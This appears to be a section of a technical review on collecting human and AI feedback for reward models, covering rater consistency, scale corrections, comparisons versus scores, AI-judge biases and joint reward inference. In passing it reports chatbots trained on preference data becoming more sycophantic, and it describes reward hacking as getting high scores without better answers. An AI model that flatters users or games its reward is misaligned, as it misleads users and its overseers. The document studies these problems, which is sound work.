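Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of prompts, dropping the less consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency within themes, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than across repeated answers. They divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings.

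A high ratio can therefore be a sign of careful judgment. Suppose Ana rates five prompts about cruelty to animals at 100 each, while Ben gives them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100 because some are much milder than others. If their ratings vary equally overall, Ben will count as less consistent, even if he would give exactly the same ratings a second time. His average is also lower, which may help explain why annotators with low ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than those with high ratios. That figure is the gap between the two halves of the group, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points, not by 13.2 as the researchers say.

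The 18.6% is uncertain too. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority vote. In an appendix, they report that 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen is 11% of the 150 prompts, so the counts fit 18.6% only if the analysis covered about 91 prompts or the researchers added the two sets of reversals together. Dropping a random half of the annotators would probably also change some verdicts near the cutoff, but the researchers don't report that comparison. They also leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

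They do propose a proper retest, in which developers would show each rater 5–8% of the items again, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250. A gap of 20 items is probably too short, since most people in Schwarz and colleagues' survey experiment could reproduce an answer they had given 127 questions earlier.

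### Generous and strict raters

A rater whose answers are perfectly repeatable can still use the scale differently from everyone else, like Ben, who considered 4 out of 7 a good mark. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after a reward model has been trained. The method describes the score that rater $j$ gives output $i$ as

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\,r_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward model's score. The offset $\beta_j$ shows how generous the rater is, and the slope $\alpha_j$ shows how many points on the rater's scale one unit of reward is worth.

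A separate fit for each person is unreliable when that person has given few ratings. Raj therefore pulls each estimate towards the average of all raters, a technique known as shrinkage. The person's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values between raters and $V_j$ is the uncertainty of the estimate for rater $j$. In PRISM, $\tau^2$ is 115.7 for the offsets, so raters typically differ from the average by about 11 points. $V_j$ is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings. The weight is then .56 for someone with 6 ratings and .91 for someone with 50. If both seem to be 20 points more generous than average, the method adds 11 points to its predictions for the first and 18 for the second.

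On PRISM, shrinkage reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6%, compared with 7.0% for separate fits. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%, so most of the improvement came from allowing for generosity. In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, shrinkage reduced the error by 5.9%. On PluriHarms, the full method reduced it by 9.7%. These gains are useful, but an error of 23 points on a 100-point scale means that differences in scale use are only a modest part of why the ratings are hard to predict.

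The offset may also reflect more than how generously someone rates. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and so judged different outputs. Someone who got poor answers would look like a strict rater if the reward model didn't capture the answers' poor quality. In PluriHarms, everyone rated items from the same list, but a high offset could reflect a sincere belief that more things are harmful. Subtracting it would then remove part of the trait being measured.

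The method also failed in several ways:

- It made predictions worse for 28.1% of the raters.
- With about three ratings per person it did worse than one common fit. It needed at least five.
- On MultiPref, where people answer on a five-point preference scale, a formula that had forecast the gains on four other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points predicted 18%. The actual gain was 0.5%.
- In a test that treated five quality scores as if they were five raters, the error rose by 171% with a reward model built on Llama-3-8B and by 110% with one built on Yi-1.5-34B.

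The correction did not help to predict which of two outputs a person would score higher. Accuracy was 68.3% with and without it.

### What cancels in a comparison

That result follows from the arithmetic of a comparison. Suppose a rater's score depends on an output's quality $q$ and on some other feature $x$, such as its length, which the rater likes by an amount $b_j$:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\,(q_i + b_j x_i) + \beta_j.$$

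Leaving out random error, the difference between the scores for two outputs is

$$s_{j1} - s_{j2} = \alpha_j\,\big[(q_1 - q_2) + b_j\,(x_1 - x_2)\big].$$

The offset cancels out, as the method effect did in the simple model of the gambles. A positive slope can change the size of the difference but not which output wins. The liking for length remains whenever the outputs differ in length. In the following example, the short output is slightly better.

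| Rater | Long output | Short output | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 60 | 65 | Short |
| Adds 10 points to everything | 70 | 75 | Short |
| Stretches the scale by a fifth | 72 | 78 | Short |
| Adds 10 points for length | 70 | 65 | Long |

Asking raters to compare outputs removes the effect of their generosity but not their preference for long or agreeable text. In Kirk and colleagues' study with 530 participants, every additional 100 characters in a chatbot's first output multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. An AI model also scored the conversations from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with ratings 2.25 points higher and 18% higher odds of being ranked first.

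The preference for agreeable text thus appeared in both formats. The researchers didn't vary length or flattery separately from everything else, and longer outputs may have contained more useful information. But two models they fine-tuned on PRISM ratings wrote longer and more sycophantic outputs than models without that training.

### When a rater's state changes

Having people rate the same outputs again can reveal a liking that changes, but not one that stays the same and so recurs in every answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters who work under stress or read distressing material for long periods may come to prefer outputs that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data.

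They use the Bradley–Terry model but let the score of each output depend on the rater's state at the time. If tiredness makes Ana mark both outputs down by the same amount, the change cancels out. If tiredness makes her value comfort more, the change cancels out only when both outputs are equally comforting.

Suppose raters in such a state make 20% of the choices, and the state raises their chance of picking the more comforting output by 15 percentage points. An overall preference of 50% then becomes 53%, and the fitted gap between the two reward scores grows by about 0.12. This is small for one pair, but a chatbot trained to maximise reward can amplify the shift if it recurs over many prompts. Adding raters would not remove the shift, because it is in the same direction each time. Shared working conditions would also make raters' answers less independent. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200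 and a correlation of .1 within groups, the average would be only as precise as one from 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating outputs grows with their exposure to distressing material, but testing this requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern the chatbots. For example, affected models should be especially validating when users write about grief or loneliness, and no warmer than usual when they ask for facts. The proposed pilot study compares three versions of one public model to check whether the measures of validation work. It can't show that raters' states caused any difference, since developers may have made a chatbot warmer on purpose.

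A developer could test this more directly by showing raters the same pairs early and late in a work shift, in random order, with one output in each pair more comforting than the other. If 30 of 100 choices change and about half of those go towards the comforting output, random error is enough to explain the changes. If 24 of the 30 go towards it, the raters' preferences have probably changed. Comparing work shifts with and without distressing material would help separate the material's effect from that of tiredness or practice.

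## Experts who both score and compare

In Bansal and colleagues' study, one group of people gave the ratings and another made the choices. Two teams have since had the same experts do both, one with legal documents and the other with paintings. Both teams concluded that comparisons produce a better ranking than scores do. The legal team checked the answers against a quality ranking it had built in advance, while the painting team looked at how well the experts agreed with one another.

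### Lawyers and a built-in order of quality

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience to judge Claude Opus 4.6's work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Each prompt named six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set them all to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 responses to each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

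For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level. The format alternated from task to task. In one format, lawyers scored the three outputs with a rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts that adds points for required content and subtracts them for faults such as invented facts. In the other, they picked the better output in each pair. No lawyer did the same task in both formats, so the study can't show how often one person's scores and choices conflict.

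| | Comparisons | Rubric | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | .908 | .150 | .758 (.494 to 1.021) |
| Win rate of the higher-level output | 66.9% | 54.2% | 12.7 points (6.7 to 18.6) |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

The win rate measures single judgments, with tied rubric scores counted as half a win. The gap looks much larger in the rank correlation because that measure first combines the judgments of all the lawyers who did a task. About 17 lawyers judged each task in each format. If each independently picks the right output 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority is right only 64% of the time. So a panel of lawyers making comparisons recovered the intended order very well, but a single lawyer's choice was only moderately better than a single lawyer's scores.

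The time saved also depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs require three scores or three comparisons, but ten require ten scores or 45 comparisons. At these speeds, the ten scores would take 47 minutes and the 45 comparisons would take 86, unless the researchers leave some pairs out.

### Does the built-in order favour comparisons?

Yang and colleagues had an experienced attorney review the outputs, then checked the levels by having GPT-5.4 compare them. It preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67, so the order had passed a comparison test before the lawyers saw the outputs. A scoring test might have gone differently, since when GPT-5.4 later scored outputs with a rubric, it gave the higher level the higher score only 42.7% of the time.

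Length is a more serious problem. The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, and "excellent" outputs were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones. To measure the effect of length, the team had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 of their earlier comparisons. The "excellent" output stayed the same, but Claude had rewritten the other output to be longer. The win rate of the "excellent" outputs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

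Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model. Suppose length helps the "excellent" output by $L$ when it is longer and hurts it by the same amount when it is shorter, while everything else contributes $Q$:

$$.703 = .5 + Q + L, \qquad .437 = .5 + Q - L.$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so about two-thirds of the advantage over chance is associated with length. With outputs of equal length, the win rate would be 57%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. However, the two figures come from different sets of judgments, and the lawyers did not score the lengthened outputs with the rubric. The share of the advantage unrelated to length is also imprecisely estimated, with an interval of 6% to 57%.

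Lawyers may have good reason to prefer the longer text. A legal memo that covers more exceptions may well be better, and the rewritten outputs may have improved as they got longer. But the experiment can't show whether a lawyer chose the longer text because they value thoroughness or because they are biased toward length.

The rubrics may have done badly because their criteria often couldn't separate the outputs, a problem that has little to do with scoring. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, outputs from different levels earned the same number of points. For example, a criterion for naming the correct filing form can't separate two outputs that both name it. GPT-5.4's scores suggest that the built-in order of the levels could also be at fault. It gave the three levels an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for required content, but subtracted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points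 for faults, which left 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. If the "excellent" outputs really contained more errors or irrelevant material, the larger deductions were correct and the built-in order was wrong. The lawyers' scores don't support this explanation for their results, since ignoring the deductions made little difference.

Lawyers with up to seven years' experience picked the higher-level output about 74% of the time, but those with 20 years or more picked it only 56% of the time. This is another reason to doubt the built-in order, since one would expect the most experienced lawyers to be best at recognising good work. However, the senior group had only seven people, so the difference could be due to chance.

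All six qualities rose together in the earlier outputs, which may have helped comparisons by making the better output obvious. Yang and colleagues tested this with outputs that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 picked the output with the higher average in 58% of comparisons, while its rubric scores favoured that output 45% of the time. The gap was about as large as before, but no lawyers took part in this test.

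Even with a fair order of quality, the cause of the advantage would be unclear. The lawyers who compared outputs saw two texts together, gave an overall verdict and had to pick a winner, while those who used the rubric saw one text and followed a list. A third group giving each output a single overall score would show how much of the difference comes from the list.

### Paintings scored singly and in pairs

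Zhao and colleagues ran a properly crossed study with 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories (flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting), and 50 paintings per category. The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared the paintings in pairs on the same five traits, with ties allowed. They judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category.

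The experts' rankings were more similar when they compared items than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank everything identically, averaged .795 for comparisons and .697 for scores. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the consensus ranged from .777 to .923 for comparisons and from .714 to .870 for scores.

The experts also used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Scoring generously doesn't by itself change an expert's ranking, but an expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s sorts 50 paintings into a few large tied groups, which hides any finer distinctions.

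Much of the advantage probably comes from the amount of data. Each painting got one score per trait from each expert, but appeared in about 24 of that expert's comparisons. A ranking that combines so many judgments will contain less random error. The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time, and the scoring took 7. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two formats more fairly by converting the scores into wins and ties for the same 612 pairs. On single judgments, the chance-corrected agreement was .373 for comparisons and .306 for scores. Comparisons kept a modest advantage, part of which may come from the ties that a five-point scale produces.

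The experts also judged 30 pairs a second time, with at least ten other pairs in between, and gave the same answer in 78% to 93% of cases. Bansal and colleagues' study lacks this kind of baseline. However, people can easily remember a painting after ten pairs, so memory may have raised the agreement.

Comparisons had their own method effects. Some experts never declared a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of pairs. Every expert favoured the painting labelled A, choosing it between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. This could be because the better painting was A more often, which would be harmless, or because the experts shared a bias towards one side of the screen, which would also make them agree with each other more.

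### Order from pairs, level from scores

Because comparisons don't show absolute quality, Zhao and colleagues took only the order from them and the level from the scores, in four steps.

1. They chose anchors, paintings on whose score the experts largely agreed. For each category and trait, they looked for two paintings at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, and ended up with three to six.
2. They estimated each painting's strength from the comparisons using Elo, the rating system from chess. All paintings start at 1500 points. The winner of a pair gains points and the loser drops some, with larger changes for more surprising results. A win between two equally rated paintings, neither of them an anchor, is initially worth 16 points.
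3. After each pass through all the pairs, they moved every anchor 15% of the way back to a target set by its score, with 400 points between neighbouring levels. An anchor that belongs at 1900 but has fallen to 1800 moves up to 1815. They made 150 passes.
4. They converted the strengths $q_i$ into scores between 1 and 5 using an S-shaped curve,

$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + 4\,\sigma(a\,q_i + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, and $a$ and $b$ are the values that best fit the anchors from all categories and traits. If the curve turned 1500 points into a 3 and 1900 into a 4, it would turn 2300 into a 4.6, since the scores can't go above 5.

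As a check, the team repeated the procedure with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of fused scores had a rank correlation of .995 and differed by .16 points on average. The choice of statistical method therefore made little difference, but this doesn't show that the scores are right, because both methods used the same comparisons and anchors. The anchors brought the two methods' scores closer together but didn't improve agreement on ranking. Without them, the scores differed by .28 points and the rank correlation was .999.

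The procedure uses comparisons as the reference format for order, much as Eid's model uses one format as its reference for a trait. If seeing two paintings side by side makes experts pay more attention to colour, the fused order will reflect that. The procedure also doesn't remove differences in strictness between the panels. No expert scored more than one category, so if the landscape panel was stricter than the others, the fused landscape scores will be too low. Correcting for each rater's generosity, as Raj did for chatbot ratings, wouldn't solve this, because the panels have no paintings in common. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit the problem beforehand by showing each panel reference paintings for every score level.

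### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Zhao and colleagues chose comparisons to determine the order largely because the experts agreed more when comparing. Agreement is a form of reliability, and a format can increase it by giving raters a shared bias. Suppose each judgment combines three unrelated parts, which are the quality of the output, a bias common to all raters (such as a liking for length) and random error. The table uses invented shares of variance for these parts.

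| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50% | 40% |
| Shared bias | 0% | 40% |
| Random error | 50% | 20% |
| Correlation between two raters | .50 | .80 |
| One rater's correlation with quality | .71 | .63 |
| Correlation of five raters' average with quality | .91 | .69 |

The raters agree much more when they compare than when they score, but their comparisons correlate less with quality than their scores do. Adding raters widens this gap in correlation, because averaging removes only random error. With unlimited raters, the correlation would reach 1 for scores but only .71 for comparisons.

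The legal study gives a hint of this in real data. When graders compared outputs, GPT-5.4-mini's ranking of the three levels correlated .61 with the lawyers' ranking, while the larger GPT-5.4's correlated only .38. GPT-5.4-mini's choices were also the easiest to predict from surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a measure where .50 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored .75 for GPT-5.4-mini, .67 for the lawyers and .57 for GPT-5.4. The smaller model may have agreed with the lawyers partly because both responded to the same surface features.

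Benchmarks of human votes have a similar weakness. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that used only the surface form of two outputs. It reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons often used to validate AI judges. An AI judge can therefore match human votes fairly often without assessing what the outputs say. This doesn't prove that the voters were superficial, since better outputs may also look different.

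### AI graders as a second method

In the legal study, all eight AI graders recovered the built-in order better by comparing than by scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level output in 89.0% of comparisons, while its rubric scores had a win rate of 46.5%. Tripathi and colleagues had found scoring safer, because an assertive or wordy style swayed AI judges more easily when they compared outputs.

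The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tripathi and colleagues gave the attractive style to the output that had lost, so a judge who followed style made mistakes. In the legal study, a grader that simply picked the longer text would have chosen the intended winner about 99% of the time. If comparing outputs makes AI graders more responsive to surface features, it would help them in the legal study and hurt them in Tripathi and colleagues' study.

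AI graders can also consistently prefer one output to another while scoring the two almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of outputs 50 times. For most pairs, the models picked the same winner nearly every time, although their average scores for the two outputs typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can exaggerate differences in quality. But the outputs averaged more than 9 out of 10, so there may have been too little room at the top of the scale for the scores to show real differences.

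On average, 13.6% of the repeated verdicts on a pair disagreed with the majority. Yagubyan calculates that 11 repetitions are usually enough to recover the majority verdict of all 50. But voting doesn't remove a recurring bias.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show how large such a bias can be. They tested 21 AI judges from nine providers with three protocols:

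- agreement, in which the judge gives one verdict per pair, which the researchers compare with a human label
- consistency, in which the judge repeats each comparison three to five times in both orders
- bias, in which the judge again sees both orders, and the researchers check whether its verdicts depend on position or length

Ignoring ties, an unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders should pick the first output half the time. Qwen 3 8B missed that rate by 19.2 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, yet their retest reliabilities were .992 and .988. High reliability doesn't show that a judge's verdicts reflect the quality of the outputs, because a judge that always picked the first one would also be perfectly consistent.

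Only these two of the 16 judges tested under both protocols had such high reliability and such a strong bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias. High reliability was also easy to achieve in this test because Norman and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. They used a single prompt template and switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so the models might behave differently in normal use.

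Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels in MT-Bench, but its kappa was only .51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. But with three equally common labels, correcting the 84.9% agreement for chance would lower it only to about .77. The rest of the gap probably comes largely from ties, since the 84.9% excludes pairs that people called equal.

A developer who adds AI feedback to human feedback might treat the AI grader as a second method in Campbell and Fiske's sense. The grader's near-perfect retest reliability is little help for that purpose, because twenty identical verdicts from one model at temperature 0 are closer to one rater's answer copied twenty times than to the answers of twenty raters. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts mostly cancels position bias, but it doesn't remove a bias toward long or confident text, which favors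 the same output in either order. If human raters share that bias, their agreement with the AI grader will look like convergent validity.

A better test is to change something that matters and check whether the grader's verdict changes. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the style or layout, while others made a claim go further than its evidence, for example by deleting "may" or extending a finding to a wider population. Three people decided which edits changed what was claimed. Seven AI judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of those that made a claim go too far. The threshold for a changed verdict was set so that harmless edits rarely crossed it. The judges detected added confidence less often than added scope.

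People and AI graders also have to answer in the same formats. Otherwise the effects of rater and format are mixed up, as they were in Bansal and colleagues' human data.

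## Reward models trained on several kinds of feedback

In the study of Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues took the order from comparisons and the level from scores. Researchers who train one reward model on several feedback channels (streams of answers, each in one format) usually assume instead that a single hidden reward $r$ lies behind all the answers. For each channel they write a likelihood, which gives the probability of the answers for any given $r$. They then multiply the likelihoods:

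$$p(r \mid D_1,\dots,D_M) \;\propto\; p(r)\prod_{m=1}^{M} p(D_m \mid r)$$

Here $D_m$ is the set of answers in channel $m$, and $p(r)$ describes which rewards are plausible before anyone has answered. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a developer who adds the squared error for ratings to the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons is already using this approach.

The multiplication is valid only if answers in different channels are independent once $r$ is known. If Ana likes long outputs in every format, her ratings and choices both depend on that liking as well as on $r$, and the product counts the liking twice as evidence about $r$.

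### What β can absorb

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one form for many of these likelihoods. They treat comparisons, demonstrations and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, in which people favour options with a higher reward:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

$\beta$ measures how closely answers track reward. People choose at random if $\beta$ is 0 and almost always pick the best option if it is very large. With two outputs, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap in reward multiplied by $\beta$.

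Ratings fit this formula less easily. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, describe a rating as a choice among scores, but every score refers to the same behaviour and so has the same reward. Taken literally, the formula would make a 1 as likely as a 10. In practice, they train the predicted reward to match the score using squared error.

A separate $\beta$ for each channel allows for random error, since a channel full of careless answers gets a low value, but it cannot represent a systematic format effect. Suppose a short output is better than a long one by one unit of reward, and raters who score them separately reflect that difference on average. When raters see the outputs side by side, they add two units to the long one for its detail. They then choose the short one with probability $\sigma(1-2)$, or 27%. Random error alone can lower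 the probability of choosing the better output towards 50% but not below it, so no positive $\beta$ can produce the 27%.

A joint model without a term for length has to account for its effect by changing the reward. Suppose $\beta$ is fixed at 1 and each output has 100 ratings, with a standard deviation of one unit. With 100 comparisons, the best-fitting reward puts the short output ahead by 0.36, and with 400, it puts the long output ahead by 0.28. The order flips at about 216 comparisons, so which output scores higher depends on how many answers the developer bought in each format. Lowering $\beta$ would reduce the influence of the comparisons, but it would do so even for those in which length played no part.

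### Ratings first, then comparisons

HelpSteer2-Preference, from 2024, shows what happens with real answers to the same prompts. As described earlier, the best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored almost the same on RewardBench (93.0 and 92.7). The second figure depended on using the strength of each preference, which annotators had marked as slightly better, better or much better ($m$ = 1, 2 or 3). Wang and colleagues tried three losses for a predicted gap $\Delta$ between the chosen and the rejected output:

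| Loss | Formula | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 91.5 |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ | 91.5 |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 92.7 |

The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. The margin loss requires a larger gap between the predicted rewards for such pairs, and it heavily penalises a model that ranks them in the right order but with too small a gap. When the predicted gap for a "much better" pair is 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

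Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the answers, but their data can't fully support that. Before training on the comparisons, they dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and the 22% with an average preference near zero. Ratings and choices are most likely to conflict on close pairs, so the filter probably removed many of the cases where the format would have mattered.

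The team combined the formats by first training a regression model on the helpfulness ratings, then continuing to train it on the comparisons with the scaled loss. This raised the RewardBench score from 93.0 to 93.7. Pushing the model's parameters beyond where the second stage had left them then raised the score to 94.1, the highest among more than 140 models at the time.

Wang and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from. Replacing the comparisons in the second stage with pairs derived from the ratings gave a score of 92.9, no better than the ratings alone, which suggests that the comparisons contained information the ratings lacked. But repeating the full procedure without 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench gave a score of 93.3. Removing so few of about 10,000 prompts should hardly matter, so the drop may simply reflect variation between training runs. If so,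 a gain of 0.7 is weak evidence.

Training in the opposite order, with comparisons first, gave 92.2, which was worse than using ratings alone. The team attributes this to a mismatch in scale. Helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4, while Bradley–Terry scores can run from about −35 to 5, so the regression stage starts with very large errors. Order could not matter if the channels were combined by multiplying their likelihoods. Two-stage training is therefore a different way to combine them, in which the model first learns from the ratings and is then adjusted to fit the comparisons.

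The finished model's scores also no longer show quality on an absolute scale, as the ratings did. Its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and an output that scored −15 was as likely to be a rejected one as a chosen one. Wang and colleagues recommend the regression model for filtering data by an absolute threshold, and the combined model for reinforcement learning, where only the order of outputs to the same prompt matters.

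They also trained chatbots without a reward model, directly on either the real comparisons or pairs derived from the ratings. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results.

| Test | How it judges | Real comparisons | Pairs from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Comparison | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena Hard | Comparison | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| MT-Bench | Score from 1 to 10 | 8.66 | 8.61 |

The team takes this as support for deliberately collecting comparisons, but the advantage is clear only in tests that also use comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained and tested in matching formats. The scores may also have been too close to the top of the scale to show a difference.

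### Shared features with separate outputs

Instead of training in stages, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained on both kinds of feedback at once. A language model turns each prompt and output into a list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, and two small layers called heads read it. One head gives an overall score and learns from comparisons. The other predicts ratings $s$ for several attributes, such as correctness and coherence. The total loss is the sum

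$$-\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top[f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r)]\big) + \big\|W_M^\top f(x,y)-s\big\|^2,$$

averaged over each dataset. The comparisons and ratings need not concern the same outputs.

They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to get high scores without giving better answers. To test for it, they used prompts unlike those in the training data and compared each reward model's scores with those of a larger "gold" model that stood in for people. They tested two versions of the joint model, one using only the comparison head and one averaging the two heads, and both clearly beat the alternatives. Averaging two separately trained models helped in reinforcement learning. But when the reward model was used to pick the best of many outputs, the average did worse than a model trained on comparisons alone, because the weaker ratings model dragged it down.

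The gold model was itself trained on human preferences. If the people who gave those preferences favoured long or confident text, the test would have treated that same bias as a sign of quality.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, once training has converged, an output's average attribute score $r_m$ has a lower bound that rises with its comparison score $r_s$:

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon.$$

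They infer that a strong comparison head can guide the ratings head, but a higher minimum for the attribute average doesn't guarantee a higher average. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, an output with a comparison score of 4 has an attribute average of at least 1, and an output with a comparison score of 2 has one of at least 0. The actual averages could be 1 and 3, respectively. The proof also assumes that the two kinds of feedback agree on the whole, which is in doubt when formats conflict.

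Separate heads have an advantage over a single reward because they can score the same response differently. If longer responses do better in comparisons but not in ratings, the comparison head can give more weight to features that reflect length. The difference then remains visible in the model, and the developer has to decide which head to use. This is similar to choosing a reference format in Eid's model.

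### Six kinds of feedback from one simulator

Metz and colleagues went beyond ratings and comparisons, and beyond text. In ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving, they generated six kinds of feedback on short stretches of behaviour:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two stretches
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a stretch with a better one
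- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

Each type of feedback had its own reward model, which was then used to train an agent. The reward models for ratings and descriptions minimised squared error, and those for the other four types minimised the Bradley–Terry loss. For demonstrations, this meant treating an expert's behaviour as preferred to random behaviour.

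Comparisons, the standard choice in AI training, had no general advantage. The two kinds of descriptive feedback usually produced the best agents, but demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. A learned reward's correlation with the true reward did little to predict how well the agent performed.

The team then combined the six reward models, either by a plain average or by giving more weight to models whose predictions were less uncertain. The combination matched the best single feedback type for one robot, HalfCheetah, but for another, Walker2d, it was no better than the average single type and sometimes worse. Early tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six.

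In this simulation, ratings and comparisons both came from the environment's true reward. Each rating was the reward sorted into one of ten bins, and each comparison favored the segment with more reward. The team added random noise to the underlying reward to imitate human error. Ratings and comparisons could therefore conflict because of the noise or the coarse bins, but never because simulated raters valued different things in the two formats.

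Demonstrations and corrections were a partial exception, because they came from expert agents that were not always optimal and so contained the experts' own habits. Rewards learned from these two types correlated least with the true reward. Metz and colleagues encourage studies with people to find out what biases human feedback contains.

### Joint inference over four kinds

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) replaced the average of separate models with the product of likelihoods. It learns one reward from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops (moments when a supervisor interrupts an agent). A neural network estimates each action's reward and how uncertain that estimate is.

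For ratings, the method uses cutpoints, the thresholds between neighbouring scores:

$$P(\text{score} = k) = \sigma(\psi_k - r) - \sigma(\psi_{k-1} - r)$$

Unlike squared error, this does not assume that the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. Cutpoints can also represent how strict a rater is. If an output has a reward of 1, Ana, whose cutpoint for a 4 is 0, has a 73% probability of rating it at least a 4. Ben, whose cutpoint is 2, has a 27% probability, although both see the same quality. Baur and colleagues did not need separate cutpoints for each rater because their simulated ratings all came from one set of cutpoints.

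The table shows results from three small grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a goal. A score of 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour. In the first three columns, each type of feedback added its own data (64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration or 256 stops). In the last three, each combination split a total of 64 answers among its types.

| Feedback | Cliff | Sparse | Trap | Cliff, 64 in all | Sparse, 64 in all | Trap, 64 in all |
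|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| Ratings | 41.1 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| Comparisons and ratings | 91.9 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 64.9 | 58.8 | 75.5 |
| All four types | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 61.9 | 52.9 | 46.3 |

When each added type increased the total amount of feedback, combining all four types looked clearly best. With a fixed total, the combination lost its advantage over comparisons alone and did much worse in the trap world. Many of the smaller differences could be chance, since the standard errors for a fixed total were often above 10 points. Some pairs still did well, notably ratings with demonstrations, which reached 99.1 in the cliff world. In three standard control tasks, combinations generally kept up with the best single type under a fixed total. A developer with a limited budget therefore can't assume that adding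 another format will make up for collecting fewer answers in the others.

Joint inference beat the average of separately trained models. Averaging scored 54.9 in the cliff world and 47.3 in the trap world, compared with 100.0 and 95.3 for joint inference with all four types of feedback. According to Baur and colleagues, averaging mixes rewards on different scales and stops one kind of feedback from filling gaps in another.

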